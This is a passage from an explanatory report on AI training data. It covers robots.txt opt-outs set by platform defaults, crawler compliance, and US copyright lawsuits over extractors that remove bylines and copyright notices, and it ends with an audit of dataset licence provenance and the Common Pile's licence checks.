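Opt-outs that a vendor set by default also reached a far larger share of its sites than opt-outs that site owners had to switch on. The opt-out was present on 95.2% of IdoSell shops and on 60–67% of Shoptet shops in Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary. At most 2.1% of the sites that used Cloudflare had switched on its ready-made robots.txt file, and 0.19% of Squarespace sites had switched on theirs. It is less clear why a third or more of Shoptet shops had no opt-out. Their owners may have cleared the setting within weeks of the update, but most users of website software are much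 less attentive than that.

### The sites missing from the list

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that refuses CCBot rarely appears in its records. Lawenda's lists came from those records and therefore left out many of the sites that object most clearly. Opt-out rates estimated from the lists are likely to be too low.

The effect was measurable in Slovakia because the country's registry publishes every .sk domain name. Lawenda drew 10,000 of the 493,505 names at random and crawled those not already on the list. The table divides the sites that responded by whether Common Crawl had recorded them.

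| Slovak random sample | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that responded | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Opt out and refuse CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt out without refusing CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |
| All opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% |

Refusals of CCBot account for the whole difference. Other opt-outs were slightly more common on the list, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance. The rate for the whole sample was 4.30%, so a researcher who used only the list would miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

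The sources of the opt-outs also differ between the Slovak list and the random sample. Vendor defaults made up 71% of opt-outs on the list and 30% in the sample, while individual files made up 22% and 47%, respectively. Shoptet's line does not disallow CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's ready-made file disallows CCBot and seven other crawlers, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list.

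For the same reason, the 2.1% figure for options is probably too low. Sites with a vendor option were at least six times as common in the random sample as on the Slovak list. But even ten times 2.1% would be well below the 60% or more for defaults, so the contrast holds. The claim that platforms set most of a country's opt-outs has weaker support. It is true of the sites on the Slovak list but not of the Slovak web as a whole, and nobody has a random sample to check it for Czechia.

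The study's other weaknesses matter less. Lawenda worked alone and checked the classification against labels from a language model. The two matched on 299 of 300 sites, which is reassuring for robots.txt files because their rules are mechanical. But the model confirmed only 40 of 49 refusals written in ordinary language. A check for missed opt-outs was too small to rule out that the study missed up to about a quarter of them.

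Some errors also work in opposite directions. Lawenda identified Shoptet shops by their robots.txt files, so merchants who had replaced the file were not counted as Shoptet customers, which may overstate the default's reach. But the crawl could not detect sites where Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers at the network level without changing any file. And 43% of the individual files in Lawenda's check looked software-generated, so fewer owners wrote their own than the figures suggest.

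### Whether a default is the owner's decision

Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". Under EU law, the right to opt out belongs to the rightholder, and it is unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision. If it does not, developers could ignore the opt-outs on thousands of Czech and Slovak shops.

A merchant chose Shoptet and can change the setting, which the help pages explain. Hamburg's higher regional court treated an agency's reservation as Kneschke's own because he used the agency to market his pictures, and a merchant uses a shop platform in much the same way. Article 4 permits mining by default, unless someone has reserved the rights. If a merchant has never thought about AI training, the platform's default setting therefore decides whether mining is permitted. There seems to be little reason to require an informed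 decision for refusing permission but not for giving it.

However, Article 4 requires an express reservation, and a merchant who has never opened the settings page has not made one. Shoptet's update changed the position of thousands of shops without any action by their owners. Many of those owners do not hold the rights to what they publish, such as manufacturers' photographs. Cloudflare was more cautious in 2025. It did not know its customers' preference on `ai-input` and said "we don't want to guess", so it left the signal out of the file it writes for them.

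Some owners may also want AI systems to use their pages. In October 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startup websites and found that 467 did not mention any AI crawler and only three refused an AI search crawler. A default that blocks too much could reduce owners' traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a Rutgers and Wharton study in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The effect on shops may be different, and Shoptet's default refuses only training.

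On balance, a default that the platform explains to its users should count as a valid reservation. A developer cannot tell from the file whether a merchant chose the setting, noticed it and left it alone, or never saw it, and ignoring all defaults would override the merchants who agreed with them. However, a default provides almost no evidence of what owners want, so surveys of consent should count it separately. A platform could avoid the problem by asking each new customer to choose, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025.

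### Whether crawlers obey

All these signals work only if the crawler cooperates. The official 2022 standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

The best-known training crawlers seem to comply with robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tracked crawler visits to the researchers' own websites and found that seven crawlers obeyed the file, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. Smaller operators complied much less. Of 23 crawlers that fetch pages for third-party AI assistants, 20 never requested robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a controlled study in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter.

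Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an AI service visits a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI says it may not, because a person started the request. Anthropic makes no such exception. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services about pages on two websites they controlled and recorded every visit. Anthropic's software had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's and xAI's software never requested it. xAI's software also identified itself as an ordinary browser, so a site could not have blocked it by name.

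The robots.txt file on both test sites allowed everything, so the experiment shows which companies' software checks for a refusal but not whether Anthropic's would obey one. OpenAI's practice also appears to have changed, because ChatGPT's assistant did obey robots.txt when *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested it directly.

Visits of this kind are for answering questions, not for training. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page that its assistant fetched could end up in the training data even though the site had refused the company's training crawler.

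A crawler's compliance with robots.txt may also make little difference if someone else already has a copy of the page. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different details, such as a different home town for the same person. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the answers to identify which crawler had supplied the information. Chatbots often returned details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Once a search engine had indexed a page, neither disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt nor taking the site offline did much to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers.

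### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, IGN and Mashable, argued in a US court that ignoring robots.txt is itself unlawful. It accused OpenAI of using GPTBot to copy its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. The claim relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The standard example is breaking the encryption on a film.

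Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim on 15 December 2025 for two reasons. First, robots.txt does not control access to a page. Under the statute, a measure controls access if people must apply information, such as a password, or a process or treatment to get in. A crawler needs none of these to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Second, OpenAI would not have circumvented robots.txt even if the file did control access. Circumvention means actively disabling or bypassing a measure, as a hacker does, and Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI only of disregarding an instruction.

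Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. In that case, however, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine was set up to withhold archived pages if a site's robots.txt disallowed it, so the file did stop people from viewing them. The court also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

At this stage the judge had to assume that the publisher's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that OpenAI ignored the files. It also does not rule out protection for stronger measures. A paywall or a server that refused GPTBot's requests would be much closer to what section 1201 protects, but Ziff Davis generally keeps its articles open and earns money from advertising.

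The same two lines of robots.txt can have more legal force in Europe, where a company that copies a page despite a valid reservation of rights may infringe copyright even if it bypasses no technical barrier. In the US, the publisher has to rely on other claims. Stein allowed several to continue, including one that OpenAI had removed copyright information from the articles.

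## Lawsuits over authors' names and copyright notices removed during extraction

Two of Ziff Davis's remaining copyright claims against OpenAI are under section 1202(b) of US copyright law. This section forbids people to remove the author's name or copyright notice from a work if they have reason to know that doing so will aid or conceal infringement. Extractors remove these details from billions of pages. Since 2022, programmers, novelists, news sites and music publishers have sued AI developers under section 1202(b). Judges have let some of the claims proceed and dismissed others, but none has ruled that a developer broke this law by running an extractor.

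### What section 1202(b) requires

Congress passed the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It protects copyright management information, or CMI, which includes a work's title, author, owner, copyright notice and terms of use, and links to any of these. On the invented *Skerry Post* page, the headline, Ruth Okell's byline, the copyright line and the Creative Commons licence would be CMI.

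Judge Jed Rakoff (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, lists four things that a publisher must allege, and eventually prove, to win a claim for removal:

1. The work had CMI.
2. The developer removed or altered it.
3. The developer did this intentionally.
4. The developer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

A separate claim applies to anyone who distributes copies of a work knowing that its CMI was removed without permission, even if the distributor did not remove it. This claim requires the same knowledge about infringement.

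These claims are hard to win because they require proof of what the defendant knew about infringement. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against photographers whose pictures had lost their metadata in software for property listings, because they had no evidence that the loss would lead anyone to infringe. Dai Prosser's name is in the same kind of metadata. Rakoff reads the ruling to mean that infringement must be a likely result of the removal, since removing a notice could always encourage somebody to copy.

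Claims over removed copyright management information (CMI), such as authors' names and copyright notices, appeal to news sites partly because courts have generally not required registration for them. The owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few sites register every article. The law also sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per CMI violation, so a site with 5,000 articles in a training set could ask for at least $12.5 million if each article counted as one violation.

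### The Intercept v. OpenAI

The Intercept, a US news site, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2024. It alleged that thousands of its articles had gone into ChatGPT's training data without their titles, authors' names or copyright notices, but it did not sue for copying. OpenAI had kept the training data for GPT-4 secret, so The Intercept relied on what the company had published about earlier models.

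In its 2019 paper on GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it had extracted text with two free tools, Dragnet and Newspaper. The training set, WebText, consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. The table gives The Intercept's account of the tools, which Rakoff had to accept as true at that stage.

| | Dragnet | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Title and author | cannot extract them | extracts them if the user wants them |
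| Copyright notice | removes it | cannot extract it |
| OpenAI's alleged use | article text only | article text only, to match Dragnet's output |

Dragnet would therefore lose Ruth Okell's name whatever the developer wanted, but Newspaper could have extracted it. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose not to collect titles and authors with Newspaper because it wanted consistent output from the two tools. If so, OpenAI deliberately left the names out, which is better evidence of intent than Dragnet's inability to extract them.

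OpenAI had also published a list of the domains that supplied the most pages to WebText, and it showed 6,484 addresses from The Intercept. OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, has 5,026. The Intercept ran both extractors on three of these pages and gave the court the results.

The Intercept had less evidence about training data from Common Crawl. Its data scientist searched a public recreation of Google's C4 corpus and found 2,753 URLs from its site. None of those articles had a copyright notice or terms of use, and the vast majority lacked both title and author. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had used a similar corpus.

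The 2,753 articles in C4 show that a common way of preparing web text removes copyright management information, but they don't show what OpenAI did. C4 was made from WET files, without Dragnet or Newspaper, and its filter dropped lines without closing punctuation, which would have removed most bylines and copyright lines.

### Why one claim survived

Judge Rakoff let the removal claim against OpenAI proceed in November 2024 and explained why the following February. At this stage, a court decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could plausibly amount to a violation. Rakoff found the named tools, the named training sets and the lists of addresses enough to allege intent. He did not expect more while OpenAI kept its recent training data secret.

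Rakoff found it harder to decide whether OpenAI had reason to know that the removal would aid or conceal infringement. The Intercept suggested that removing the names concealed OpenAI's own copying. He did not see how deleting a byline from a private database could conceal anything.

Rakoff accepted The Intercept's other theory, about ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT sometimes repeats an article word for word, and a user who receives the text without a byline or copyright notice may publish it without realising that it is copyrighted. The Intercept's data scientist had obtained three such passages. OpenAI had also promised to cover the legal costs of commercial users sued for infringement, and Rakoff took this as a sign that it expected some of them to infringe.

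OpenAI objected that the three passages were short and came from contrived prompts. It also argued that it learned of the problem only after building the datasets. Rakoff replied that, according to the complaint, OpenAI was still building training sets in the same way. Three passages would be weak evidence at trial, but they were enough for the claim to continue.

The distribution claim failed because The Intercept had no facts showing that OpenAI or Microsoft had distributed its articles. It alleged that the two companies exchanged training data, citing their partnership and a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, "we have the data". Rakoff read the full interview and concluded that the remark was more plausibly about Microsoft's rights and its own capabilities. He also dismissed the removal claim against Microsoft because the complaint did not connect the company to the removal of CMI.

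### Raw Story v. OpenAI

Two weeks before Rakoff's November order, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same New York court dismissed a very similar case, in which the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of removing CMI from their articles. She held that the sites had not shown a concrete injury, which the US Constitution requires of anyone who sues in a federal court. In her view, an article without its byline harmed nobody while it stayed in a training set, and ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of theirs. She thought the sites' real grievance was the unpaid use of their work, which section 1202(b) does not cover.

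OpenAI made the same argument against The Intercept, citing a 2021 Supreme Court case about a credit agency that had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The Court held that people whose files had never left the agency could not sue. Rakoff rejected the comparison because the Court had likened the false files to defamation, which harms someone only when another person learns of the false statement. Copyright is a property right, he reasoned, and a person can violate it without showing the copy to anyone.

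Later rulings have favoured Rakoff's view. Judge Sidney Stein found a sufficient injury in Ziff Davis's case, and so did the Ninth Circuit in a case against GitHub, where a substantial risk of harm to the programmers was enough. McMahon's observation about the real grievance has held up better than her ruling, since a site that objects to OpenAI's use of its articles would hardly be satisfied if OpenAI had kept the bylines.

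### Concord v. Anthropic

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They also claimed that Anthropic had removed copyright management information (CMI) from the lyrics, but Judge Eumi Lee dismissed that claim in March 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI lawsuits, the publishers had not specifically alleged that Anthropic intentionally removed anything.

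Hussain and Gordils (2025) explain in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* that Lee also saw a contradiction in the complaint. The publishers acknowledged that Claude sometimes names a song's writers, which suggested to Lee that Anthropic had not removed the CMI from every work. This doesn't follow, because Claude could have learned who wrote a famous song from an encyclopedia.

The publishers amended their complaint in April 2025 and added details about extractors. They alleged that Anthropic had tried jusText on a web page that contained footnotes, a copyright owner's name and the notice "© 2019". JusText kept all three, while Newspaper removed them, which Anthropic allegedly considered "a significant improvement". The publishers alleged that Anthropic's cofounders chose Newspaper because it was better at removing copyright management information (CMI).

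Lee revived the claim in October 2025, in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). At that point, Anthropic did not dispute that it removed CMI intentionally, only that it had reason to know the removal would conceal infringement. It argued that the account of the extractors showed at most that it wanted to remove CMI, "but not at all as to why".

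Lee disagreed. Some of Anthropic's cofounders knew that language models memorise much of their training text and repeat it. A model trained on lyrics with their notices would presumably repeat some of the notices, showing people that it had trained on protected songs. Lee found it plausible that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know that removing the notices would hide the use of those songs.

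Lee thus relied on concealment, the theory that had puzzled Rakoff, and did not consider whether removing the copyright management information (CMI) also concealed infringement by Claude's users. She also let the distribution claim continue, on the basis that Claude's answers contained lyrics without their CMI.

The story about jusText is less convincing because jusText also removes most footers. It might keep a notice that shares a block with a long footnote, and something like that may have happened on the page in the complaint. But one page is not enough to tell which tool removes more notices across a whole crawl. It is also unclear what Anthropic thought had improved, since Newspaper removed the footnotes too.

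The publishers alleged that Anthropic used Newspaper on The Pile as well as on Common Crawl. But The Pile consists of plain text, and its makers had already run jusText on the web pages in it. Newspaper works on HTML, so it would have had nothing to extract there.

### Infringement and fair use

In *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California dismissed the copyright management information (CMI) claim in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by authors. He reasoned that removing a notice cannot conceal an infringement if there was none. He had just ruled that Meta's copying of the authors' books for training was fair use, which makes copying lawful without permission. He doubted that Congress meant to protect someone who makes fair use of a work but punish them for removing "some boilerplate" along the way. Deliberately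 violating section 1202 for profit can also be a crime, and Chhabria found it inconceivable that facilitating a lawful use could be criminal.

A New Jersey judge took the opposite view in 2015, partly because section 1202(b) does not require an infringement to occur. Chhabria replied that this covers cases where the infringement never happens, but Meta had completed its copying, which was lawful.

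His reasoning defeats only the concealment theory, which is the only theory left in the authors' case. The Intercept's surviving claim depends instead on infringement by ChatGPT's users. A ruling that OpenAI's training was fair use would not excuse a user who publishes an Intercept article as their own, so The Intercept could still argue that the missing byline made that infringement more likely.

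US judges have not agreed on whether training is fair use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, but let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed towards trial. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, but his ruling depended on the evidence in that case. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, notes that the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would dilute the market for theirs. In February 2025, a Delaware judge had rejected a fair use defence in a case about Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross Intelligence had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to build a competing research tool that was not generative. The case then went to the Third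 Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware. Judge Lee has yet to decide whether training Claude on song lyrics is fair use.

### Answers without notices

Chatbots also leave out copyright management information (CMI) when they answer, whether or not the extractor removed it earlier. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) held that the tools created new works that had never contained CMI, rather than removing it from existing copies of the code.

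The programmers also argued that the companies had removed copyright management information from the code before training. The court did not consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an extractor can violate section 1202(b) when it prepares training data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the case as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. This view has some merit, because if every answer without a credit counted as a removal, publishers could use section 1202(b) against almost anything a chatbot repeats and would have little need for an ordinary infringement claim.

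The ruling makes distribution claims based on chatbot answers harder to win in California. If Claude's version of a lyric is a new work that never had a notice, nobody removed a notice from it. The publishers would have to trace the missing notice to the training data.

### Ziff Davis and the published WebText sample

Stein let both of Ziff Davis's CMI claims against OpenAI continue in December 2025. Like Rakoff, he accepted that removing CMI from the training data could help users infringe. He also allowed the distribution claim, although Rakoff had dismissed a similar one in The Intercept's case.

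Ziff Davis had better evidence of distribution. OpenAI had published a sample of WebText on GitHub, and Ziff Davis alleged that it contained the full text of hundreds of its articles without their copyright notices. The licence allowed anyone who downloaded the sample to copy, modify and sell it.

Ziff Davis also relied on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI argued that showing an answer on a screen is public display, not distribution. But OpenAI's terms of use transfer ownership of the answers to the user, and Stein thought this was enough at the pleading stage. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling on chatbot answers does not bind Stein, a New York judge. Even if Stein followed that ruling, the WebText sample would still be a published copy of the articles without their notices.

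On Stein's reasoning, publishing a training corpus that contains articles without their notices is probably distribution, though a publisher who sues would still have to prove what the defendant knew about infringement. AICC contains such articles, under a licence that lets others copy them. A company that keeps its corpus secret avoids the risk of a claim over distributing it.

Storing the page address with each article might help. At the hearing, OpenAI argued that a link to an article is itself CMI, because the law's definition of CMI includes links to such information. Stein did not decide this, because the articles in the WebText sample had no links. If OpenAI is right, a corpus that keeps the addresses keeps some of the CMI. But section 1202(b) forbids removing any CMI, so keeping the address would not excuse deleting the author's name.

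### The 2026 summary judgment hearings

Both sides in Concord's case asked Lee in spring 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where no important facts are in dispute. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns only whether Anthropic copied the lyrics and whether that was fair use, so the publishers did not seek a ruling on CMI. In April, Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users, which leaves the CMI claim more dependent on concealment.

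Anthropic asked Lee to reject the CMI claim altogether. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that, after almost two years of collecting evidence, the publishers "have not identified a single work in suit from which Anthropic removed CMI". Anthropic also argued that the publishers had not shown the required intent and knowledge.

If Anthropic is right, the claim should fail, however suspicious Anthropic's choice of extractor was. To prove that Anthropic removed a notice, the publishers need a page that had one and the text Anthropic extracted from that page. Common Crawl's WARC files could supply the original page if someone recorded its address and crawl date. Many lyrics come from fan sites and other third parties, and some of those pages may never have had the songwriter's name or the publisher's notice.

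The Ninth Circuit ruled in Doe v. GitHub while Judge Lee was considering the motions. Anthropic told her the next day that the ruling supported its case, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling helps Anthropic on the claim about Claude's answers, but the court did not rule on the removal of copyright management information (CMI) from training data, which is the basis of the allegations about Newspaper and jusText.

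EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the first hearing, on 21 October, ended without a ruling. Lee seemed open to the fair use defence that day, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not announced a decision by early December, so the hearings have not resolved any questions about CMI.

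The music company BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026, in one of two related cases that are at an earlier stage. Its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic "cleaned" its data with extractors that removed copyright management information (CMI). Anthropic has asked Judge Lee to dismiss that claim, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) gives the hearing date as 24 February 2027.

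Concord and other publishers have filed a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed claims in that suit on 4 November but allowed the publishers to try again. The CMI claim was probably among the dismissed claims, since PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged only that claim and the one about Claude's outputs.

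### Removing clutter and removing CMI

Developers can say they chose an extractor to get clean text and that it removed the notices along with the rest of the clutter. Whether this defence works depends partly on facts that no court has yet established.

| Statement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used Dragnet and Newspaper to make WebText | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI used the same or similar methods for later models | The Intercept's allegation |
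| OpenAI published Ziff Davis articles without their notices | Ziff Davis's allegation, with examples |
| Anthropic preferred Newspaper because it removed notices | the music publishers' allegation |
| Removing CMI for a fair use cannot violate section 1202(b)(1) | Chhabria's ruling, which other trial judges need not follow |
| Copilot and Codex do not remove CMI when they generate code | the Ninth Circuit's ruling |
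| Removing CMI with an extractor is unlawful | no ruling either way |

Publishers have a good argument that the removal is intentional. A developer who knows that notices are in footers, and picks a tool that deletes footers, intends in any ordinary sense to delete the notices. Developers do know this, since *DataComp-LM* and the rules for MinerU-HTML's benchmark both treat copyright notices as unwanted text. Newspaper can extract titles and authors, so a developer who uses it but leaves them out could easily have kept them.

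In the developers' favour, an extractor treats a copyright notice like a cookie banner. It would delete the footer of the *Skerry Post* page whether or not it contained a licence. Most developers also choose their tools for speed, amount of text or benchmark scores. Keeping the notices could do harm, because a model might learn to put a newspaper's name on text that the newspaper never published. Ziff Davis itself complains that ChatGPT wrongly attributes content to its sites.

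In a footnote, Rakoff contrasts a reader who removes CMI from a downloaded article to make it easier to read with a copywriting firm that removes it and sells the article to clients as its own work. He thinks the firm probably violates the law and the reader probably doesn't, because the firm's conduct is much more likely to lead to infringement. Like the reader, an AI developer wants readable text, but it also sells a product that sometimes reproduces the article for other people.

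On balance, the publishers have the better argument about intent. Removing copyright management information can be intentional even if it wasn't the developer's ultimate goal, so wanting clean text is a weak defense. The developers have the better argument about knowledge. A developer that simply wanted clean text can still have reasonable grounds to know that the removal will conceal infringement, but its choice of tool is poor evidence of that knowledge, so the publishers need further evidence.

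To prove concealment, plaintiffs need to show that the model would have repeated the notices if the developer had kept them. An experiment could test this by training two models on the same lyrics pages, one with the footers and one without, and counting how often each produces a notice along with a lyric. The result is hard to predict. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and copyright notices are very repetitive, but deduplication might have removed many of the longer notices whichever extractor the developer chose. Either result would be better evidence than a comment about footnotes on one page.

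Developers could avoid much of this dispute by storing each article's title, author and copyright notice in separate fields next to the text. Newspaper and trafilatura can already extract titles and authors, though developers would need another tool for many of the notices. The model would still train on the same clean text. A publisher could still object that the training text has no byline, but it would be much harder to argue that the developer was trying to hide the article's source.

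## Licences and source records: an audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, and the Common Pile

Storing an item's author and licence in separate fields helps only if the next person to use the dataset copies those fields. Many developers build datasets from other people's datasets, and each can release the result under a new licence. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 3,916 public datasets to their original sources and found that a dataset's licence does not reliably indicate the terms of the material inside it.

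### Tracing sources by hand

The audit covers 3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video datasets from 1990 to 2024. The text datasets are for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions, so the audit excludes huge web corpora such as FineWeb. The speech datasets are for speech recognition.

AI researchers who knew each field traced every dataset to its original material, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers. They kept separate records of the licence that a dataset's creators had chosen and the terms of its sources, such as a website's terms of use. If an AI model had written part of a dataset, they also counted the terms of the company behind that model. When the sources had different terms, they labelled the whole dataset according to the strictest ones.

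YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data (about 535,000 hours) and 71% of the video data (about 800,000 hours). Before 2018, speech datasets relied mainly on phone calls, audiobooks and recordings that researchers organised themselves. Older video datasets drew more on films, photo-sharing sites and stock sites.

Over a trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens of text came from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia. Text generated by AI models grew fastest, from less than a thousandth of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to a tenth by 2024. A large part of it came from the models of OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers from using the output to build competing models.

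### Permissive licences on restricted sources

The table compares the datasets' own licences with their sources' terms. "Content" means tokens for text and hours for speech and video.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with a restricted source | 88% | 23% | 70% |
| Content in datasets with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 34% |
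| Content in datasets with a restricted source | 99.8% | 79% | 99% |
| Content that both licence and sources leave open to commercial use | under 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

According to the paper's summary, less than 33% of datasets have a restrictive licence, but over 80% of the source content carries non-commercial restrictions. The first figure is a share of datasets and the second is a share of content, but the gap is just as wide when both are measured by content. The figure for speech is slightly under 80%.

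The second half of that sentence is overstated in two other ways. First, a source counts as restricted if its terms forbid crawling, AI development or building a competing model, as well as if they forbid commercial use. OpenAI's clause against competing models would matter a great deal to a rival company but very little to a linguist. Second, one restricted source is enough for all of a dataset's content to count as restricted. This probably explains how 99.8% of the text can count as restricted even though about half of it comes from encyclopedias and Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use.

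The mismatch is still large. For 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video, the dataset's licence allows commercial use or is missing, but at least one source has a restriction. A company that checked only the licence would miss that restriction. Whether it binds someone who got the material third-hand is an open legal question, and Longpre and colleagues let developers choose their own standard.

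A few very large datasets account for most of the restricted speech. Less than a quarter of the speech datasets have a restricted source, but they contain 79% of the hours of speech.

### One video through four stages

Suppose Ruth Okell of the invented *Skerry Post* films the ferry captain explaining the winter timetable and uploads the video to YouTube under CC BY, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit her. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for openly licensed videos. The table shows her video's path through three later datasets, all invented.

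| Stage | Licence shown | Okell's name | YouTube's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on YouTube | CC BY | yes | yes, on another page |
| Transcript | CC BY | only by looking up the video's ID | no |
| Cleaned transcript | Apache 2.0 | no | no |
| Mixture | non-commercial | no | no |

A speech laboratory downloads the video and transcribes it with speech recognition software. The laboratory correctly fills in its dataset's fields for the text, the video's ID and the licence. The dataset has no field for the site's terms, so it omits the ban on crawling.

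A second team removes the "ums" and joins the captain's short phrases into paragraphs. It also deletes the ID column, because a model doesn't need it, and releases its code and the text under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. The release omits Okell's name and licence, so anyone who reuses the text will break the condition that they credit her, probably without knowing the condition exists.

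A third team mixes the cleaned transcripts with fifty other datasets, one of which is for non-commercial use only. To be safe, the team gives the whole mixture a non-commercial licence. Companies will avoid Okell's interview, although she was happy for them to use it. A permissive licence would have hidden the restriction on the non-commercial dataset.

Nobody in this chain acted in bad faith, and keeping the ID column would have prevented most of the damage. The audit shows that the last problem is common. Only 21% of the text is in datasets with a non-commercial licence, but 96% is in collections that include at least one such dataset. Most collections don't make clear which licence applies to which part, so a careful company may have to discard much text it could have used.

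### How the Common Pile checks licences

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and included only text that was in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Their corpus is about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, parliamentary debates, wikis and source code. CC BY text qualifies, but the *Skerry Post*'s text doesn't because its CC BY-NC licence forbids commercial use.

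The team's main worry was licence laundering, in which someone reposts another person's work under a licence they have no right to give. For example, a fan can upload a television interview and mark it CC BY. An automatic check of the label would not catch this, so the team tried to use only sources where the copyright holder had supplied the licence. It rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts and a large index of research papers for this reason. It also dropped wikis of song lyrics or transcripts.

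For its YouTube transcripts, the Common Pile team hand-picked over 2,000 channels that publish original material under CC BY, then transcribed 1.1 million of their videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. This selection is good evidence that the licences are valid, but YouTube's ban on crawling still applies. Under the audit's rule, one restricted source makes a whole dataset restricted, so the Common Pile would count as restricted. That seems too harsh for a corpus of mostly public documents, and it is a reason to treat the audit's percentages with some care.

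For web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons markers, using a pattern adapted from *C4Corpus*. Many matches were wrong, often because the licence applied only to a picture, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept 537. The search probably missed other sites, because many show their licence as an image. Some authors also give contradictory terms, such as "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY".

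Source code came from the Stack V2, an existing collection whose makers had already used software to detect each repository's licences. Kandpal and colleagues required every licence detected in a repository to be open, which is stricter than checking only the main one. This check would still miss code that a programmer had pasted in from elsewhere without its licence notice, which is another form of laundering. To train their models, Kandpal and colleagues then kept code in 15 programming and markup languages and used classifiers to select well-documented, educational code.

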